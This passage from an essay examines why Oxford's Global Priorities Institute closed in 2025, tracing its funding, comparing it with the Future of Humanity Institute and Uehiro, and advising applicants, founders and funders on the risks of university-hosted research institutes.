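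GPI could have made an easier comparison before the 2023 merger. Forethought was paying its stipend both to students who spent June in Oxford and to students who didn't, and GPI later invited former Forethought fellows who had missed the summer programme to apply for the new one. Both groups had passed Forethought's selection, so comparing their later work would have given some idea of what the visit added to the stipend. The students who stayed away may have been less interested to begin with, or just busy in June, and asking them why on the application form would have helped to separate the two.

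## Why it closed, and how to judge a university as a home for research

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, and the reason is not public. *History of GPI*, which serves as the institute's closing notice, gives the date but no cause. Neither Oxford nor the institute's staff or funders appear to have explained the decision elsewhere. Universities sometimes do give reasons for closing an institute. University College London announced in February 2026 that it would close its Institute of Advanced Studies that July because the institute was not financially sustainable, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026).

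### Where the money came from

GPI opened with gifts from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and two investors, Luke Ding and Shamil Chandaria. Ding's pledge helped to secure the core academic posts. Chandaria committed £1 million, a fifth of the £5 million that Hutchinson gave as the cost of endowing one post. The University of Oxford said his gift would help to ensure the institute's "long-term stability".

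Most of the money that outsiders can trace came from Open Philanthropy. Its first grant, in February 2018, eventually came to £2.41 million over five years. Open Philanthropy expected it to pay for three early-career fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars. In April 2020 it gave another $3.3 million, mainly to hire more fellows without tenure. It granted a further £2.39 million over four years in June 2021, and £2 million over two years in August 2022.

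Open Philanthropy provided two more rounds of funding in 2023, £2.07 million in February and £2.395 million in October, both for operating costs. It lists six rounds in all, worth about $17.6 million, and none after October 2023. This was a lot of money for a philosophy and economics institute, but it was fixed-term, so GPI had to keep persuading someone to renew it.

### The question about shrinking funds

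The commenter who asked about the missing summer fellowship in November 2024 had looked at this list. Open Philanthropy had made three grants between August 2022 and October 2023 and apparently none since. The commenter also had the impression that GPI had stopped hiring postdocs, and asked how it could broaden its research agenda on a shrinking budget.

Vivalt replied on 1 December that funding was "not as free as it was previously" but that the comment was misleading. She said that GPI had other funders, that grants could support work many years ahead, and that the dates on Open Philanthropy's website did not match when GPI had applied for or received money. The commenter apologised and corrected the post.

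Vivalt was right about the inference. A four-year grant appears on the list only once, which can look like four years without funding. But the reply didn't address postdoc hiring or give a figure for how long GPI's money would last. Someone deciding whether to apply for a job there would have learned little more than that money was tighter.

In the same reply, Vivalt said she was leaving for personal reasons and that Adam Bales would be acting director "in the interim", which suggests that GPI still expected to appoint a successor. Bales was the fourth person to run the institute since the start of 2022. In June 2025 the Princeton philosopher Jacob Nebel gave the Parfit Memorial Lecture, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026). GPI closed in July.

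These dates don't establish why GPI closed. Its funding may have run out, since the two-year grant would have ended around August 2024 and the four-year grant around June 2025, just before the closure. But Open Philanthropy gave no end date for its 2023 grants, and outsiders don't know what the other donors were giving. The dates fit a failure to find a new director equally well. They also fit a decision that the work no longer needed an institute, or a disagreement with the university that never became public. Several of these explanations could be true at once. Anyone who cites the closure as proof that Oxford was hostile, or that funders had lost interest, is guessing.

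### The Future of Humanity Institute

The guess about Oxford is based on what happened to FHI, which belonged to the same faculty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005. In its closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, FHI said the Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

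Staff have given their fullest account of this to the journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. All the former employees Ough interviewed thought the freeze was meant to throttle their work. They had once counted the emails it took to get a small grant into FHI's account, and from then on they used "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, as a unit of administrative effort. The delays affected research too. Jan Kulveit, who led a Covid forecasting project there, was offered philanthropic money to extend it worldwide. The extension never happened because the money was for outside software engineers, which made it too difficult for the university to accept. Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher, described "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", according to the student newspaper Cherwell.

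Other former staff put some of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who resigned in August 2021, told Bostrom in a letter that he had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. FHI had also grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff weren't philosophers. It once asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received.

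According to Bostrom, the university said it closed FHI because it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. In 2023 the university had suspended and investigated him over a racist email from 1996, before concluding that he did not hold racist views. He says he asked whether the email had influenced the closure and was told that it hadn't. Oxford has published only a general statement about reviewing its structures, and the faculty's chair declined to comment, so almost all the detail comes from one side.

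The same faculty treated GPI differently from FHI. Open Philanthropy funded GPI through Oxford in June 2021 and again in October 2023, when FHI could not raise money. The faculty was also still letting GPI hire, and GPI advertised a senior research fellowship to start in September 2023, at £50,300 to £58,284 a year (PhilJobs' *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy*). Ough calls GPI less zany and "more academically legible", which is a plausible reason for the difference. GPI's researchers wrote for philosophy journals, and the faculty judged people by their articles in such journals.

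GPI outlasted FHI by only fifteen months, but there is no evidence that the same thing closed both. Comparing the two institutes from 2021 to 2023 is more useful. The same faculty treated them very differently in those years, which suggests that a research group's relationship with its host faculty matters at least as much as which university it joins.

### A centre that moved out of the faculty

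FHI's senior staff discussed moving to the physics faculty, joining a college or leaving Oxford altogether. None of these plans worked, partly because staff didn't want to give up the connection with Oxford.

The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which also began in the Faculty of Philosophy, did manage to move out of it. In October 2024 it became the Uehiro Oxford Institute, which sits directly within the Humanities Division, the level of the university above the faculty. Its long-standing donor, the Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, paid for the change. Over the following year or so, the institute took on five postdocs and hosted 46 visitors. In summer 2026 it was looking for a new director.

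So Oxford was willing to expand a philosophy institute that depended on a donor, only six months after closing another. Unlike GPI and FHI, Uehiro had a part-time master's degree, which it describes as one of the university's most successful programmes. Teaching takes time away from research, but an institute with fee-paying students is probably harder to close, because someone else would have to teach them.

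Uehiro is not obviously less vulnerable than GPI was to losing a donor's support. Its director, Roger Crisp, wrote that the generosity of the foundation that funds it "has made possible everything we do". The foundation has supported Uehiro for many years, but GPI had several funders.

### What a university gives and what it can withhold

A university's clearest advantage is in training students. An independent group can pay a doctoral student but can't award the doctorate. GPI could fund a DPhil, supervise it and draw on the rest of the faculty for examiners and seminars.

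The standing a university gives researchers is harder to measure, but FHI's staff put up with years of obstruction to keep it. A university also helps researchers publish in journals, because few other employers will pay someone for the years it may take to write, revise and publish a paper in a journal like *Ethics*, even though anyone can submit one. Forethought, an independent non-profit with offices in Oxford and Berkeley, publishes mostly on its own website.

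The need for visas is a weaker reason to base research at a university than it used to be, at least for groups with some money. Forethought tells applicants in *Careers* that it expects to be able to sponsor UK or US visas for research roles in most cases.

In return, the host faculty gets a veto over hiring and fundraising. This is worse than an ordinary shortage of money because donors can't fix it by giving more. FHI had willing donors and people who wanted to work there, but for much of its last three years it couldn't take the money or hire them.

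A university still seems a good place for a young philosopher or economist who wants a professorship, since Hutchinson was probably right that it is hard to return to academia after leaving. But it is a poor choice for a group that needs to hire programmers next month or publish before a law passes.

### Are independent groups any safer?

Defenders of universities can reply that independent groups close as well. Forethought, which now works on how society should prepare for superintelligent AI, is a fair test of that reply. It is separate from the foundation that paid GPI's summer fellows, although MacAskill has been involved in both. Forethought's *Donate* lists GPI and FHI among the organisations in its field that no longer exist, and says that they inspired Forethought.

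Forethought had enough money to last until mid-December 2026 on its baseline budget, and needed another $2.4 million to reach June 2027, according to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). It has probably raised more since, because it was advertising an operations job in August 2026 and still publishing research in October. But an organisation that plans about a year ahead can't easily offer a four-year contract. Forethought is also expensive to run, with a 2026 baseline budget of $4.1 million for about 13 staff, or roughly $317,000 each, including programme costs and overheads.

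Research teams inside a funder can close too. Coefficient Giving wound down its team for prioritising among global catastrophic risks in 2025. Replying to Ozzie Gooen on the EA Forum, the team's former lead confirmed this and explained that the staff who made grants in each area knew more about it and had better contacts. The separate team therefore ended up helping with other people's projects and trying to improve how the organisation evaluated grants, and leaders decided that its members would be more useful elsewhere. The equivalent approach worked better in global health, where there was more research to draw on and more to gain from quantitative models. Another of the funder's research teams, Worldview Investigations, ended the same year because its members left for other jobs.

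The reply is therefore correct, but the two arrangements are still not equal. Independent groups can run out of money, lose their staff or be harmed by a reorganisation. A university institute can fail in all these ways and also lose its host's approval. Oxford partly makes up for this by requiring the money for a whole contract before hiring. GPI was fragile, but its postdocs' contracts were probably more secure than most jobs at a charity.

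### What carried on

Vivalt had argued before the closure that GPI should matter less as a place. In the December 2024 reply, she described its economics and psychology teams as "stubs" and said most of the work GPI supported in those subjects happened elsewhere. Universities want variety in their departments, so they rarely hire several people who work on the same narrow questions, and postdocs who succeed eventually become faculty somewhere else. She reasoned that if a field does well, most of its research must end up outside the institute that started it. This was already happening, which she took as a sign that global priorities research had matured.

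Events since then give this some support. PhilEvents' *The 16th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* announced a meeting in Oxford on 23 and 24 June 2026, almost a year after GPI closed. It listed 23 speakers. Five were at Oxford, one was at the non-profit Eleos AI Research, and the rest were at other universities, such as Vanderbilt, Texas, Stockholm and Western Australia. Both organisers were at Oxford. The Uehiro institute also counts the 2025 Parfit lecture among its own highlights.

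A workshop is the cheapest part of what GPI did, though. The speakers already have jobs, and they can keep meeting for years on a small budget, but they can't easily replace the predoctoral posts or the four-year fellowships. The announcement also covered only philosophical questions, so it isn't evidence about the economics research. Vivalt's argument works well for a field that already has enough professors, but less well for one that still needs to train them, because in a scattered network it isn't obvious who would pay for the next postdoc.

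### What to check before joining, founding or funding one

Applicants should ask when the money for their own post runs out, and whether the employer already holds all of it. They learn much less from an institute's total funding. For example, Open Philanthropy gave the Global Priorities Institute £2.395 million in October 2023. If that grant had to support 15 researchers at a full cost of £90,000 a year each, the annual bill would be £1.35 million and the money would last about 21 months, compared with 36 months for a three-year contract. The £90,000 is an assumption, but a reasonable one for people on about £55,000 once the employer has added pension contributions, tax and overheads. At £75,000 each the money would last just under 26 months, and at £110,000 about 17.

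GPI had other funders, so this is not an estimate of when it ran out of money. Oxford's rule would also have prevented it from using the grant this way. A three-year contract for one researcher would cost £270,000, so the grant would pay for eight complete contracts and leave the other seven people without one. An institute in this position looks healthy for a long time, because everyone already there has a secure contract. The warning sign is that it stops hiring, so applicants should ask when it last appointed a postdoc and whether it has renewed anyone's contract recently.

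Doctoral students should also make sure that their main supervisor has a post in the department, not just in the institute, so that someone can still read their thesis if the institute closes.

Before accepting the first gift, founders should settle with the university who can freeze hiring, on what grounds, and how much notice staff would get. It also helps to keep some money outside the university, as GPI did when it received grants through the charity Effective Ventures, although the university can still veto university jobs. Somebody senior should have time to maintain a good relationship with the faculty, and a founder who sees that relationship failing should leave early. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

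Money may soon be easier to find than it was for GPI. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, and non-profits are preparing for the donations. If the donations arrive, more new groups will have a harder time getting permission to hire than raising money.

Funders should make grants last as long as the contracts they pay for, and decide on renewal at least a year before the money runs out, because academic hiring can take most of that year. They could also fund fewer posts for longer. On Hutchinson's figure, endowing all 15 researchers would have cost about £75 million, over five times what Open Philanthropy gave in total, but endowing only a director's post would have cost £5 million. A funder who doesn't intend to renew should say so early and pay for a final year, including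 the work of finding out what became of the trainees.
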